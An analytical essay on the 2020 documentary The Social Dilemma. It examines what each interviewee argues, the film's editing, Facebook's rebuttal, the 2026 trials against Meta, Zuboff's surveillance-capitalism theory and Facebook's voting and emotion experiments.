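# The interviewees of The Social Dilemma and what each of them argues

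## How the film was made and who speaks in it

*The Social Dilemma* is a 2020 documentary about social media companies and the software they use to hold people's attention. Its director, Jeff Orlowski, had previously made two films about climate change, *Chasing Ice* and *Chasing Coral*. He built this one largely from interviews with people who had worked on the services it criticises, intercut with acted scenes about a fictional family. It premiered at the Sundance Film Festival in January 2020 and reached Netflix on 9 September that year. In its first 28 days, 38 million households in about 190 countries watched it, according to *Tristan Harris on the need to change the incentives of social media* (Wiblin and Harris, 2020), a podcast interview with the film's central speaker. (The Harris cited here is Keiran Harris, the podcast's producer.) By November 2021 the film had won two Emmys and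 more than 100 million people had seen it, according to the Center for Humane Technology's *Behind the Curtain on The Social Dilemma* (2021).

### How an advertising-funded feed works

Facebook, YouTube, Twitter and similar services are free for most users. They make their money from advertisers, and the longer a user stays, the more advertisements they can show. Early feeds listed friends' posts in chronological order. In Mizuho's *Speaker Series with Jeff Orlowski, Award-Winning Filmmaker and Founder of Exposure Labs* (2021), Orlowski says that companies then let a computer choose the order, and counted it as an improvement if someone stayed for 34 minutes a day instead of 28 (the numbers are his illustration).

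A recommender system is software that chooses and orders what each user sees, usually by predicting what that user will do next. It bases its predictions on engagement, which means any user activity the service can count, such as time spent, clicks, likes, comments and return visits. Engineers give the system an objective, a measurable result to increase, such as watch time, and the system learns from its data which choices increase it. Companies also try out changes with A/B tests, in which they show two versions of a feature to randomly chosen groups of users and keep the one that scores better. The system doesn't take into account whether a post is true, or whether the user was later glad to have seen it, unless somebody finds a way to measure those things and adds them to the objective. Orlowski thinks engineers persuaded themselves that time spent, which was easy to count and made money,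 was a sign of quality.

### Production

Orlowski came to the subject in 2017 through Tristan Harris, whom he knew from Stanford. Harris had been a design ethicist at Google and then co-founded the Center for Humane Technology, a non-profit that campaigns against how technology companies compete for attention. In The Moveable Fest's *Jeff Orlowski on How Society Got Too Entangled*, Orlowski recalls talking with Harris for months about a possible film, and says that people from inside the companies were very hard to find at first. The crew found them through Harris's network. They spent roughly the first year following Harris around, and every interview led to introductions to new subjects, as the producer Larissa Rhodes explains in TheWrap's *‘The Social Dilemma’ Director on the ‘Underlying Question’ That Drove the Film*. The team kept the production quiet for fear of leaks. Interviewee Joe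 Toscano says on camera that he spent eight months going back and forth with lawyers before sitting down.

The film's money came from outside the industry. Orlowski says in Science & Film's *Director Jeff Orlowski on The Social Dilemma* that his team turned down funds that looked questionable, and that he had final cut. The team filmed in 2018 and 2019. After Sundance, they revised the film in March and April 2020 and added material on COVID-19 rumours. The interviews mostly predate the pandemic, although the film looks like a response to it.

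The Social Dilemma's *FAQ* says the film features former employees because the film-makers wanted the problem's root causes "as told by the people who contributed to its creation". It adds that the people who created the problem cannot be the ones relied on to solve it, and promises that the campaign around the film will "pass the mic" to activists and to people whom the technology has harmed. Harris was more candid about the persuasive value of using former employees. In *‘Social Dilemma’ Star Tristan Harris Responds to Criticisms of the Film* (Kantrowitz, 2020), he said that many researchers, especially Black researchers and women of colour, had been warning of the problem for a long time, but that hearing it from insiders made the film "rhetorically powerful".

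### The 21 interviewees

The official list, in The Social Dilemma's *The Film*, has 21 names. The grouping below follows what each person contributes.

| Group | Interviewee | Background at the time of the film |
|---|---|---|
| Former insiders | Tristan Harris | Former design ethicist at Google; co-founder of the Center for Humane Technology |
| | Tim Kendall | Former director of monetization at Facebook; former president of Pinterest |
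| | Justin Rosenstein | Former engineering lead at Facebook and product manager at Google |
| | Sandy Parakilas | Former operations manager at Facebook and product manager at Uber |
| | Jeff Seibert | Former senior director of product at Twitter |
| | Alex Roetter | Former senior vice president of engineering at Twitter |
| | Bailey Richardson | Early Instagram employee |
| | Joe Toscano | Former experience design consultant at Google |
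| | Lynn Fox | Former head of corporate PR at Apple; former communications executive at Google |
| | Aza Raskin | Former head of user experience at Mozilla; inventor of the infinite scroll |
| Outside critics | Jaron Lanier | Computer scientist and virtual reality pioneer |
| | Shoshana Zuboff | Professor emerita at Harvard Business School |
| | Roger McNamee | Early Facebook investor |
| | Cathy O'Neil | Data scientist and author of *Weapons of Math Destruction* |
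| | Rashida Richardson | Legal scholar; former policy research director at the AI Now Institute |
| | Randima (Randy) Fernando | Co-founder and executive director of the Center for Humane Technology |
| Observations and statistics | Guillaume Chaslot | Former YouTube engineer |
| | Renée DiResta | Research manager at the Stanford Internet Observatory |
| | Jonathan Haidt | Social psychologist at New York University |
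| | Anna Lembke | Medical director of addiction medicine at Stanford |
| | Cynthia Wong | Former senior internet researcher at Human Rights Watch |

Two of these classifications are debatable. Chaslot is also a former insider, but his main contribution is what he measured after leaving YouTube. Raskin worked at Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser and is not one of the companies the film criticizes. Ten of the 21 interviewees had worked at Google, Facebook, Instagram or Twitter.

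Orlowski did not interview everyone who speaks in the film. Chamath Palihapitiya, once Facebook's head of growth, and Sean Parker, its first president, make two of the film's bluntest admissions: that the company set out to manipulate users' psychology and that its founders knew it. Both appear only in archive footage, as do Mark Zuckerberg and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa, so Orlowski had no chance to ask any of them what they meant. Lembke's teenage children, James and Mary, do talk to the crew about their screen time, but they are not on the official list.

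### How the editing makes one argument

Scraps from the Loft (2020) has published a transcript that names the speakers. The film opens with people settling into chairs and giving their credentials. Several say they are worried. Seibert believes nobody intended the consequences, and Fox says "There's no one bad guy." Then the interviewer asks what the problem is. Seibert swallows, Rosenstein says it is hard to give a single, succinct answer, and Harris laughs. Alarming news clips lead up to the film's title, and the next scene shows Harris backstage, rehearsing a talk. He says the industry has a problem that has no name and comes from one source, "like, one…", as the music rises over him.

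A reviewer for The New Republic complained that Harris never gets to finish that sentence. In *‘The Social Dilemma’ Is a Half-Missed Opportunity*, Raicu, who directs an internet ethics programme at Santa Clara University, argues that the montage of pauses makes the interviewees look as if they had never considered the question, though they have plenty to say about it in the rest of the film. Both complaints are fair, but the sequence serves to present several grievances (addiction, stolen data, false news, polarization) as a riddle with one solution. The film offers its answer a few minutes later, when Kendall recalls choosing advertising as Facebook's business model. Orlowski told Mizuho that his subjects themselves traced the problems to a single source, but on screen it is mainly Harris who does so.

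The next sequence joins remarks by seven people into what sounds like a conversation. Lanier asks what Google and Facebook are being paid for. McNamee says that Silicon Valley used to sell products and now sells its users. Raskin, admitting that the point is "a little even trite", says that advertisers are the customers and "we're the thing being sold". Harris adds the slogan that if you are not paying for the product, you are the product, which Orlowski nearly left out as overused. Kendall describes how companies compete for users' time, and Rosenstein concludes that they sell our attention. Lanier calls this "a little too simplistic" and says that the product is a slight, gradual change in what people do and think. Zuboff then argues that the companies sell certainty, which requires good predictions and therefore a great deal of data.

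The editing makes Lanier seem to correct Rosenstein. It also makes three different claims sound like one claim growing more precise. A company can sell an hour of someone's attention without changing the person, and can sell an accurate prediction of a purchase without having caused it. The sequence spends only a few seconds on the substantial question of whether the business depends on changing behaviour, as Lanier holds. Loeb's review, *Flamethrowers and Fire Extinguishers*, describes the academics as lending "theoretical heft" to the insiders' recollections, as they do in this sequence. In the film, even the name for Zuboff's theory, surveillance capitalism (a business that collects data on people's behaviour in order to sell predictions of it), comes from Harris, in a clip cut between two of hers.

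The editing changed the subject of one of Harris's remarks. In the film, he tells an audience that technology has begun to overwhelm human weaknesses, and that this is "checkmate on humanity". He told Kantrowitz that the checkmate line came from another part of the talk, about deepfakes, which are computer-made images, voices and video that pass for real. He thought the film-makers' version was a natural extension of his point, but accepted that the criticism was fair.

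### The family and the three AIs

The acted story is about a teenager named Ben, his sisters Cassandra and Isla, and their parents. Ben's feed draws him into a fictional political movement called the Extreme Center, while Isla becomes miserable over comments about her looks. In a control room behind Ben's screen, three identical men, all played by Vincent Kartheiser, decide what he will see. They stand for engagement, growth and advertising revenue, the three goals Harris attributes to technology companies. When Ben puts his phone away, they calculate that news of his ex-girlfriend has a 92.3 percent chance of bringing him back. The percentage is invented, as is the 3.262 cents they charge a hair wax brand for his attention.

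In Connecticut College's *The Social Dilemma*, Vickie Curtis, one of the film's writers, explains that the team used fictional scenes because the film had a lot of talking heads, which audiences find hard to sit and watch. The team had storyboards drawn and cut them into the documentary to see whether the scenes would fit. Some of the fiction comes straight from the interviews. For example, the time-locked box in which Ben's mother shuts the family's phones is a real product that Kendall had used on himself.

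Critics liked the control room least of anything in the film. Kantrowitz told Harris that the interviewees describe systems nobody fully understands, while the audience sees three men plotting against a boy. Raicu makes the same objection and adds that some viewers may not even realise the men represent software. A recommender system has an objective but takes no pleasure in meeting it. The interviewees describe the software more carefully. Rosenstein warns on camera that even talking about "an AI" is just a metaphor. Curtis, speaking after the release, called the algorithm "radically indifferent".

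Harris answered that what the characters do in the scenes is close to the truth. He said Facebook really did have a growth team, and its "People You May Know" feature suggested the friends most likely to keep a user active. He had understood the script as showing amoral algorithms, each maximizing its own goal. He conceded that the objection to how the scenes look was "a fair critique", and said he was a subject of the film, not its director. His answer seems about right. The division of labour among the three men is defensible, but a smirking actor inevitably suggests intent, and most of the former insiders deny that anyone intended the harm.

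### Missing voices

Nir Eyal wrote *Hooked*, a handbook on building habit-forming products. He says in Nir and Far's *Review of The Social Dilemma* that he gave the film-makers a three-hour interview in August 2018 and that they used none of it. He had told them that people can control their use of these services with fairly simple techniques, and he believes they cut him because this "didn't fit the predetermined narrative". That is his inference, and he sells books on the subject. The team had enough material for six to eight hours, so they must have discarded a great deal. His absence leaves the film without a speaker who knows habit-forming design well and thinks it less powerful than Harris does. A reviewer for the Hoover Institution counted only one commentator in the film who does not criticise social media.

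No current employee of the companies speaks in the film, except in archive clips. Facebook objected in its published reply that the commentators "haven't been on the inside for many years", InsideHook reported. This is true of some of them, such as Parakilas, who worked at Facebook in 2011 and 2012.

Other critics wanted different experts. In a *Slate* review that Portside republished, Pranav Malhotra named Safiya Noble, Sarah T. Roberts and Siva Vaidhyanathan, scholars who study how technology companies reflect and amplify inequality. He objected that repentant executives were getting attention at the expense of activists who had been at work for years. A reviewer in *The Psychologist* asked why the film had not drawn on scientists from more of the relevant disciplines. Orlowski and Rhodes told the Center for Humane Technology in 2021 that if they were making the film again, they would include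 a wider range of researchers, along with activists and people whom social media had directly harmed. The researchers might bring some disagreement, but the activists and people harmed would mostly add more critics of social media.

How the speakers were chosen matters more for some claims than for others. A single manager who was present when decisions were made can be enough to show what a company was trying to do, and is more believable for having needed a lawyer before talking. The interviews are a poor guide to how many people in the industry share the alarm, because Orlowski found his speakers by asking critics to introduce him to others. Their agreement is also weaker evidence than 21 separate opinions would be, because Harris, Raskin and Fernando founded the same organisation and Harris calls DiResta a colleague. Having run engineering at Twitter gives nobody special knowledge of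 whether feeds make teenagers depressed or voters more extreme, so on those questions the film has to rely on the five people at the bottom of the table.

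## What the former employees say they built

Tim Kendall was closer than the other former insiders to the decision they blame, which was to make money from advertising. Facebook hired him in 2006, when it was about two years old, to work out how it would earn money. He recalls that he and his colleagues envied Google for having both a useful service and a "parallel money machine", and that he was among those who pushed for advertising. He also describes talk at Facebook of giving Mark Zuckerberg "dials" to get more users in Korea one day and slightly more advertisements the next.

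All of that is first-hand, but Kendall's claim that every such company has the same precision goes beyond what he could have learned in his jobs at Facebook and Pinterest. He also has no inside knowledge to support his statement that these services are "killing people" or his fear of civil war. He is a better witness to his own habits. While president of Pinterest, he hid in the pantry with his phone when his two young children wanted his attention.

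In the film, Kendall says that he and his colleagues were naive about the harm. He was harsher on 24 September 2020, when he told a House subcommittee that Facebook had taken "a page from Big Tobacco's playbook" and worked to make its service addictive from the outset. Both accounts can be true if the company meant to create a habit but didn't consider its effects. The only remedy he offers in the film is his own practice of allowing his children almost no screen time.

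### Experiments, e-mails and a machine with a goal

Sandy Parakilas says companies constantly run tiny A/B tests on their users to find the best way "to get users to do what you want them to do", which he calls manipulation. A/B testing isn't necessarily manipulative, since a clinic could use it to find out which reminder makes fewer patients miss appointments. His argument also depends on his claim that the companies test for what suits them and not the user: "they want us to look at more ads". He wants legislation, and points out that many laws govern the sensitive data telephone companies hold, while almost none cover privacy online.

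Jeff Seibert describes the e-mail that tells a user a friend has tagged them in a photo. He asks why the e-mail doesn't contain the photo, implying that leaving it out makes the user open the service to see it. Seibert worked at Twitter and photo tagging was a Facebook feature, so this isn't inside knowledge, but anyone who received such an e-mail could check it. Tristan Harris adds that Facebook "dialed the hell out of" tagging once it saw the effect. Harris never worked at Facebook and doesn't say how he knows this.

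Seibert speaks more directly from his own work when he says that a recommender system learns on its own how to keep people on the service longer, and that no one fully understands how it does so. Bailey Richardson, an early Instagram employee, says much the same. Parakilas overstates the problem when he concludes that people have "almost lost control", because engineers still choose the system's objective and can replace it, even though they may be unable to explain why one post outranks another.

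Seibert proposes no remedy in the film. Richardson, who thinks the internet has come to feel like a giant mall, wants technology leaders to talk openly about what has gone wrong so that others can build something better. Joe Toscano compares pulling down a feed to refresh it with getting a reward at unpredictable times. He would tax companies on the data they collect and process, metering it like water. The tax would discourage hoarding data, but a company that paid it could still autoplay videos.

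### Raskin's tilted floor and Rosenstein's whale

Aza Raskin is best known for infinite scroll, a page that keeps loading new material so the reader never reaches the bottom. He doesn't mention it in the finished film, judging by the transcript from Scraps from the Loft. He says there that Facebook, contrary to a common belief, has no interest in selling people's data, because it is worth more as raw material for models that predict what they will do, and "whoever has the best model wins".

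Raskin also gives the most careful account of influence of any of the insiders. He says services "tilt the floor" of human behaviour. Anyone can still walk uphill, but fewer people do, and across billions of users a small tilt matters. This partly answers Nir Eyal's objection that people can control their use with simple techniques, because we can't infer how many people will resist from the fact that each of them could. But the tilt is only a metaphor, and Raskin gives no measure of how strongly services influence people.

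Justin Rosenstein, who helped invent Facebook's Like button, says his team wanted to "spread positivity and love" and that teenagers getting depressed over too few likes was "nowhere on our radar". He knows firsthand what the team intended, but he has no special knowledge of teenagers' depression. He argues more broadly that unregulated companies will keep cutting down trees and killing whales because both are worth more money dead than alive. Now "we're the tree, we're the whale", he says, because a company earns more from a person staring at an advertisement than from a person living a full life.

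Economists would call this an externality, a harm that falls on someone outside the deal. Rosenstein's comparison of users to trees is weaker than it sounds, because a tree gets nothing from the logger, while users get messages, news and entertainment, and can leave. He therefore has to show either that leaving is hard or that the damage reaches people who never signed up. He also concedes that cable television sells attention to advertisers and polarizes its viewers, which makes the internet a more efficient version of an old business. He puts his hope in regulation and "collective will", and has deleted the social media apps from his phone.

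Alex Roetter, who ran engineering at Twitter, says he expects little from the companies themselves because they have to grow revenue and usage every quarter, and the bigger they get, the harder it is to change. He does not let his children use social media at all. Lynn Fox only lists her employers and denies that there is a villain.

### Harris at Google

Harris speaks far more than anyone else in the film, but his firsthand account mostly covers one episode, which he dates to 2013. He was on the Gmail team, burnt out and feeling addicted to e-mail, and he noticed that nobody at Gmail was trying to make it less addictive. Working at night, he wrote a slide presentation arguing that about 50 young designers in California were making decisions that would affect two billion people. He sent it to 15 or 20 colleagues, and by the next day 400 people had it open at once. He later heard that Larry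 Page, Google's co-founder, had been told of it in three separate meetings, but nothing came of the presentation.

The episode is good evidence that many Google employees shared Harris's worry and that it led to no change he could see. It isn't evidence that Google designed Gmail to be addictive, because Harris noticed only that nobody was working against the habit.

Harris bases his general account on his knowledge of the wider industry and on Stanford's Persuasive Technology Lab, which taught how to use psychology in design to change what users do. He says many companies use the principle of the slot machine to meet their goals for engagement, growth and advertising revenue. A person who refreshes a feed doesn't know whether anything good will appear, and the uncertainty keeps them refreshing. Harris insists this technique is deliberate. Some of the uncertainty surely is, but friends post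 at irregular times whatever a designer does, and e-mail is unpredictable in the same way.

He also distinguishes tools from manipulators. A bicycle, he says, sits unused until somebody wants it, and nobody complained that bicycles were ruining society. Social media "has its own goals" and uses people's psychology to pursue them. The distinction would be clearer if it depended on whose purpose an interruption serves. An alarm clock also interrupts people, but it serves the sleeper who set it, while a notification that a company invents to bring someone back serves the company.

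### Weaknesses before strengths

The most ambitious claim in the film is also Harris's. People watch for the day when computers surpass human strengths, take jobs and become smarter than we are. He thinks they have missed an earlier moment, when technology "exceeds and overwhelms human weaknesses". The argument seems to need four premises:

1. People have mental weaknesses that they don't notice and can't correct at will.
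2. Exploiting a weakness takes less ability than matching a strength.
3. Technology companies have the means to find these weaknesses, and the means keep improving while the brain stays the same.
4. The companies' goals differ from those of their users.

Harris argues that technology can overpower people long before it becomes more intelligent than they are, and that it already has.

Harris argues for the first two premises using magic tricks, which he learned at about five. The example supports both, since he could fool adults with doctorates, who were far cleverer than he was. Kendall, Seibert and Raskin add that knowing the platforms' tricks didn't stop the tricks from working on them. These are anecdotes, but they come from people who should have been better able than most to resist.

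The third premise is weaker. Randima Fernando, who founded the Center for Humane Technology with Harris and Raskin, says that processing power has grown about a trillionfold since the 1960s while the brain has not evolved at all. But nobody in the film shows that persuasion has grown in proportion to processing power. Harris names e-mail as his own worst addiction, and e-mail has no recommender system choosing messages to keep him reading, which suggests that much of the addiction comes from an older technique that doesn't need AI. At a conference in Chicago, another participant tells him that newspapers and television each brought a "new level" of influence too. Harris replies that something is distinctly new this time, and points to the thousands of engineers and the supercomputers behind the screen.

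The fourth premise is only partly true, because people would leave a feed that never gave them anything they wanted. Even if all four premises were true, they wouldn't prove Harris's conclusion that crossing this one line is the root of addiction, polarization, radicalization, outrage and vanity. They show that such harm is possible before computers are very intelligent, but not that these five problems have one cause or that humanity crossed a line at a particular moment. The "checkmate" remark that ends the passage was originally about deepfakes, which exploit a different weakness from the one that makes it hard to put down a phone.

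He proposed more concrete remedies outside the film. Speaking to Wiblin and Harris in 2020, he suggested that Congress could ban finely targeted advertising on the largest platforms and make them charge subscriptions, with a subsidised basic version for people who can't pay. He also wanted engineers interviewing for jobs at Facebook to ask what it was doing about its business model. Like several speakers at the end of the film, he recommends turning off notifications, but he compared relying on such measures to building a nuclear plant in a town and telling residents to buy their own hazmat suits.

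### Facebook's reply

Facebook answered in a seven-point statement, *What 'The Social Dilemma' Gets Wrong*. Some of it doesn't rebut the film. For example, the company protests that it doesn't sell users' information, but Raskin says the same on camera. It also points out that Netflix used an algorithm to recommend the film. This is a fair point, and an awkward one for Harris's subscription plan, because Netflix relies on subscriptions and still has reasons to keep people watching.

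Facebook's strongest point is about time spent on the service. It says that its News Feed teams have no incentive to build features that increase it, and that in 2018 it changed the feed to favour "meaningful social interactions" over things like viral videos, after which people spent 50 million fewer hours a day on Facebook. That is roughly two minutes for each of its 1.4 billion or so daily users. The example counts against Roetter and Harris, who say the business model makes changing course almost impossible. It also supports Kendall's claim that the company has dials it can turn, since it plainly used one to cut those hours.

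Facebook's new objective was still a form of engagement, with more weight on commenting and sharing and less on watching. In September 2021 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Facebook's own researchers had warned that the change was rewarding outrage. The report drew on internal documents that Frances Haugen, a former employee, had copied.

Facebook also complained that the speakers had left years earlier. A more recent insider, Arturo Béjar, has since made some of the same criticisms. He worked at Facebook from 2009 to 2015 and returned as a contractor from 2019 to 2021, according to Fortune (2026). In August 2026 he testified against Meta, Facebook's parent company, and called autoplay, like counters and infinite scroll "inherently unsafe for teenagers", as reported in NPR's *Whistleblower Arturo Béjar leads testimony in landmark trial against Meta* (2026). Facebook's reply had listed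 its time-management tools. Béjar said Meta's optional safety settings were "designed to fail" because most people never turn them on.

### The evidence in court

At least two of the film's interviewees testified in the trials of 2026. One was Raskin, who told a jury in Santa Fe on 26 February that he couldn't stop using his own invention, infinite scroll. He mostly avoided the word "addiction", according to Swift (2026), in *'Infinite scroll' inventor tells N.M. Meta jury he fell prey*. As a fact witness, he could speak only from experience. In the Center for Humane Technology's *Why the Meta Verdicts Are a Big Deal*, he recalls that Meta's lawyers objected whenever he began to discuss the effects of incentives. They also suggested that somebody else had blogged about infinite scroll a couple of months before he invented it. The state's lawyers got round the restriction by having him read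 aloud a funding presentation that he, Harris and Fernando had written in 2018. The court separated what a witness had seen from what he inferred, which the film rarely does.

New Mexico won its case on 24 March, when the jury found 75,000 violations of the state's Unfair Practices Act and set the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each, a total of $375 million, according to a briefing by the New Mexico Department of Justice. The case was mainly about misleading the public and failing to protect children from predators, so it is weaker evidence about addictive design than Harris and Raskin's enthusiasm suggests. The internal messages they quote are also mostly about child safety, which an employee called "an explicit non-goal" for that half of the year in a message from 2020. In a 2019 message closer to the film's subject, a vice-president asked Zuckerberg for 24 more staff to study problematic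 use and build tools against it, but the company refused.

Harris and Raskin cared less about the money than about what the court might make Meta change. Harris hoped for an end to autoplay. Raskin wanted judges to slow Meta's pages by 100 or 200 milliseconds, too little to notice but enough to drive some users away, and to adjust the delay as the company's conduct improved or worsened. Judge Bryan Biedscheid found that Meta had created a public nuisance and ordered more conventional remedies. He required Meta to pay another $567 million and imposed five years of measures, including monthly limits on teenagers' use and restrictions on notifications (FOX Business, *New Mexico court orders Meta to pay $567M, overhaul teen protections*). Meta said it would appeal.

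The Los Angeles trial dealt directly with addictive design. The 20-year-old plaintiff, K.G.M., said she had started using YouTube at about six and Instagram at nine, and that likes, recommendations, infinite scroll, autoplay and unpredictable rewards had got her addicted and fuelled her depression (Fortune, 2026). Anna Lembke, the film's addiction specialist, appeared as her expert witness and identified nine features of Instagram and YouTube as potentially addictive for young users (Swift, 2026, *Plaintiff's addiction expert faces Meta cross-examination in social media trial*).

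Zuckerberg told Congress in 2024 that he didn't give Instagram's teams goals for increasing time spent. California Insider's *Meta Chief Zuckerberg Testifies in High-Stakes Social Media Addiction Trial* reports that the plaintiff's lawyer produced internal material in which Meta employees described the algorithm as "absolutely tuned to maximize engagement". Both statements could be true, since engagement covers more than time, but the employees' description supports what Seibert and Harris said on film.

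On 25 March the jury found against Meta and YouTube (Common Dreams, *'Earthquake for Big Tech'*, 2026). In June a judge refused to overturn the verdict (MediaPost, *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*, 2026), and in July Meta appealed (ABC News, *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame*, 2026).

People still disagree about whether "addiction" is the right word. Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, testified that he doesn't think people can be clinically addicted to social media (Huamani and Ortutay, 2026, *Instagram chief says he does not believe people can get clinically addicted*). A Meta researcher had written to a colleague that Instagram "is a drug" (Common Sense Media, *Statement on Landmark Social Media Trials in California*), but that is an employee's remark, not a research finding. Techdirt's *The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Are Built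 On A Scientific Premise* (2026) objects that experts reject the science behind the verdicts and that the lawyers relabelled editorial choices about other people's posts as product defects. A jury deciding whether a company was negligent towards one young woman can't resolve the scientific question.

Later cases have led more often to settlements than to findings. On 26 August Meta agreed to pay $17 billion and strengthen its child-safety measures to settle the claims of 47 states, ending the trial at which Béjar had testified, according to PBS News' *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026). In October it settled with a teenage plaintiff during another trial, according to Claims Journal's *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial Testing Claims Social Media Caused Depression* (2026).

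The disclosures cast the most doubt on the insiders' most generous claim, that nobody intended the harm. That may well be true of the people who built the first feeds and buttons. But by 2019 at the latest, senior staff were asking for help addressing problematic use and not getting it. A company that carries on after such warnings can't say the harm was unforeseen, even if it still doesn't want it.

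### The same argument, applied to AI

Harris takes the verdicts as confirmation, saying that all of it was predictable from the incentives he and Raskin described in 2013. He hopes society will address the problems with AI early instead of waiting a decade for the lawsuits. The two had already linked social media to AI in a March 2023 talk, "The AI Dilemma". They called social media humanity's first contact with AI, a contest that humanity had lost, and called the new systems that generate text and images the second. They argued that a technology that gives people power starts a race, which ends badly unless the competitors coordinate.

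Both men appear in *The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist*, Daniel Roher's documentary about the promise and dangers of AI, which opened in American cinemas on 27 March 2026. According to the Center for Humane Technology, the film's 40 speakers include optimists as well as critics. The panel is broader than Orlowski's. Roher, who was about to become a father, asks several of them whether they want children. In the clip broadcast by KVCR News (2026), Harris's only reply is "I..."

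Harris kept returning to the AI race in his interviews that autumn. In TMZ's *A.I. Ethicist Tristan Harris Says Tech Race Is Battle of Companies, Countries* (2026), he described it as a race between companies, countries and billionaires' egos. In Masters of Scale's *The race no one can win*, Raskin explains why winning looks so valuable: "Nukes don't make better nukes, but AI does make better AI". Whoever first automates writing software might therefore gain a lead nobody can close.

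Less of the film's argument carries over to AI than Harris implies. In both cases, competition pushes companies into doing what none of them would choose alone. But the claim about human weaknesses doesn't apply, because an AI company can race recklessly without exploiting anyone's psychology. Being right about feeds also doesn't show that Harris is right about AI. The direction in which incentives push companies doesn't determine how far they will go. In 2018, for example, Facebook gave up 50 million hours of use a day under the same business model.

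The remedy for AI is also different, because a judge can order Meta to limit teenagers' hours on its apps, but no court has authority over every country building AI. In Democracy Now!'s *The AI Doc* (2026), Harris says the race will change once the competitors are more afraid of everyone losing than of losing to each other.

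## The theories of Zuboff, Lanier, O'Neil and McNamee

The former employees mostly describe the numbers they had to increase, while Shoshana Zuboff tries to explain why their companies wanted so much data about people. *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (Zuboff, 2019) describes a business that treats human experience as free raw material and records it as data. The company uses some of the data to improve its service. It feeds the rest, which she calls "behavioral surplus", into software that predicts what people will do, and sells the predictions to other businesses. Competition creates demand for better predictions, and companies eventually discover that the surest way to predict behaviour is to steer it. One of her examples is Pokémon Go, a phone game that guided players towards restaurants, bars and shops that had paid to take part.

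In the film, Zuboff says that tech companies sell certainty and trade in "human futures", much as other markets trade in oil or pork-belly futures. She finds the slogan "you are the product" too weak, because she thinks the prediction is the product and the user is only an input (The Intercept, 2019).

Zuboff's comparison with pork belly futures is loose. A futures contract obliges someone to deliver the pork, but an advertiser on Facebook buys a chance to show someone an advertisement, with no guarantee of a customer. Good predictions still make money, because advertisers waste fewer advertisements on people who would ignore them. Companies can make these predictions without steering anyone, so Zuboff needs separate evidence for the last step of her theory, that they do steer people. In the film, she cites experiments that Facebook ran on its users.

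### The two Facebook experiments

Zuboff says that Facebook ran "massive-scale contagion experiments", that it used "subliminal cues" to get people to vote in the midterm elections, and that it learned to affect behaviour and emotions without users noticing. Her account combines two studies. The reference to massive-scale contagion comes from a study of emotions, and the reference to voting comes from an earlier experiment.

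The voting experiment took place on 2 November 2010, the day of the US congressional elections. *A 61-million-person experiment in social influence and political mobilization* (Bond, Fariss and colleagues, 2012) describes how Facebook randomly divided the American adults who visited the site that day into three groups. About 60 million saw a box at the top of their feed that encouraged them to vote, linked to polling places, offered an "I Voted" button and showed the faces of up to six friends who had already clicked it. Another 611,000 saw the box without the faces, and 613,000 saw no box. The researchers then checked public voting records for 6.3 million users.

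Turnout was 0.39 percentage points higher among people who saw their friends' faces than among people who saw no box. The standard error was 0.17, so the true effect could plausibly be anything from about 0.06 to 0.72 points. The box without faces made no difference. Bond and colleagues estimate that the message produced 60,000 extra votes directly and another 280,000 through users' close friends, together about 0.14 percent of the voting-age population. They add that friends talking face to face may explain some of the effect on close friends.

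"Subliminal" is the wrong word for the Facebook experiment, because a subliminal cue is too brief or faint to notice and users were shown a box with a button on it. They didn't know they were in an experiment, though, and National Geographic's *A 61-million-person experiment on Facebook* says they took part "unwittingly".

The emotion study, which Adam Kramer, Jamie Guillory and Jeffrey Hancock published in 2014, covered 689,003 users for one week in January 2012. Facebook hid some posts containing positive words from one group and some containing negative words from another, and hid posts at random from comparison groups. People who saw fewer positive posts used about one fewer positive word in every thousand they wrote, and slightly more negative ones. Hiding negative posts had the opposite effect. The largest of these shifts was a fiftieth of a standard deviation. It isn't clear that anyone's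 mood changed, because the researchers counted words, and people may write less cheerfully when their friends seem glum without feeling worse themselves.

The study also found that people who saw fewer positive posts wrote about 3 percent fewer words overall. This effect was larger and matters more to an advertising business.

Zuboff is right that these users were unaware, since people don't notice missing posts. The researchers counted acceptance of Facebook's data policy as informed consent. The journal's editor, Verma, wrote in *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction* that Facebook, as a private company, had no obligation to follow the American rules on human research, but that its practices might not have been fully consistent with obtaining informed consent and letting participants opt out.

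The experiments support Zuboff's complaint about secrecy much better than her claim about certainty. A company that could guarantee behaviour would have produced an effect larger than 0.39 points. Small effects can still matter, and Bond and colleagues point out that George W. Bush won Florida in 2000 by 537 votes. If Facebook had shown the box only to one party's supporters, it might have swung an election that close without outsiders knowing. There is no sign that Facebook did this, but the possibility supports Zuboff better than the argument she makes on screen.

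### Should the market be illegal?

Zuboff wants to outlaw markets in human futures, and points out that societies already outlaw markets in organs and slaves. The comparison is hard to apply as it stands, because selling a person harms that person whatever the buyer intends, while many predictions of behaviour are harmless, such as a supermarket's guess at how much bread its customers will want.

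She was later more specific at the Carr-Ryan Center for Human Rights' panel *Surveillance Capitalism, Power, and our Democratic Future*, held at Harvard on 16 October 2025. According to Yoder, she said that society must abolish the mechanisms of surveillance capitalism and "not just regulate" them, beginning with the secret, large-scale extraction of data. This position is easier to defend because it would forbid taking the data without restricting the supermarket.

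Zuboff's book has a good reply to the possible defense that users agree to the data collection. She cites two University of London scholars who worked out that buying one Nest thermostat, with all the connected devices and apps, would mean reviewing nearly a thousand contracts. Current Affairs' *Putting the ‘Capitalism’ in ‘Surveillance Capitalism’* (2021) adds that people who need Google's products for work or school can't simply stop using them.

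Evgeny Morozov, a critic of the technology industry, raises a deeper objection. He argues that Zuboff blames a new kind of capitalism for what ordinary capitalist competition would have produced anyway. If he is right, companies that lost their data would look for another way to exploit their users. In *Surveillance Capitalism and the Challenge of Collective Action*, Zuboff (2019) stresses that surveillance capitalism is an economic creation, so democracies can constrain or outlaw it. Her point answers the claim that technology made it inevitable, but not Morozov's objection.

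Her claims about democracy have also grown bolder. Zuboff (2022) argues in *Surveillance capitalism or democracy* that a society can't have both. At the 2025 panel, she said that the share of the world's people living in democracies fell from 51 percent in 2004 to 28 percent in 2024, and added, "This is causality." Two trends over the same 20 years can't establish causation, particularly when the period also included a financial crisis and several wars.

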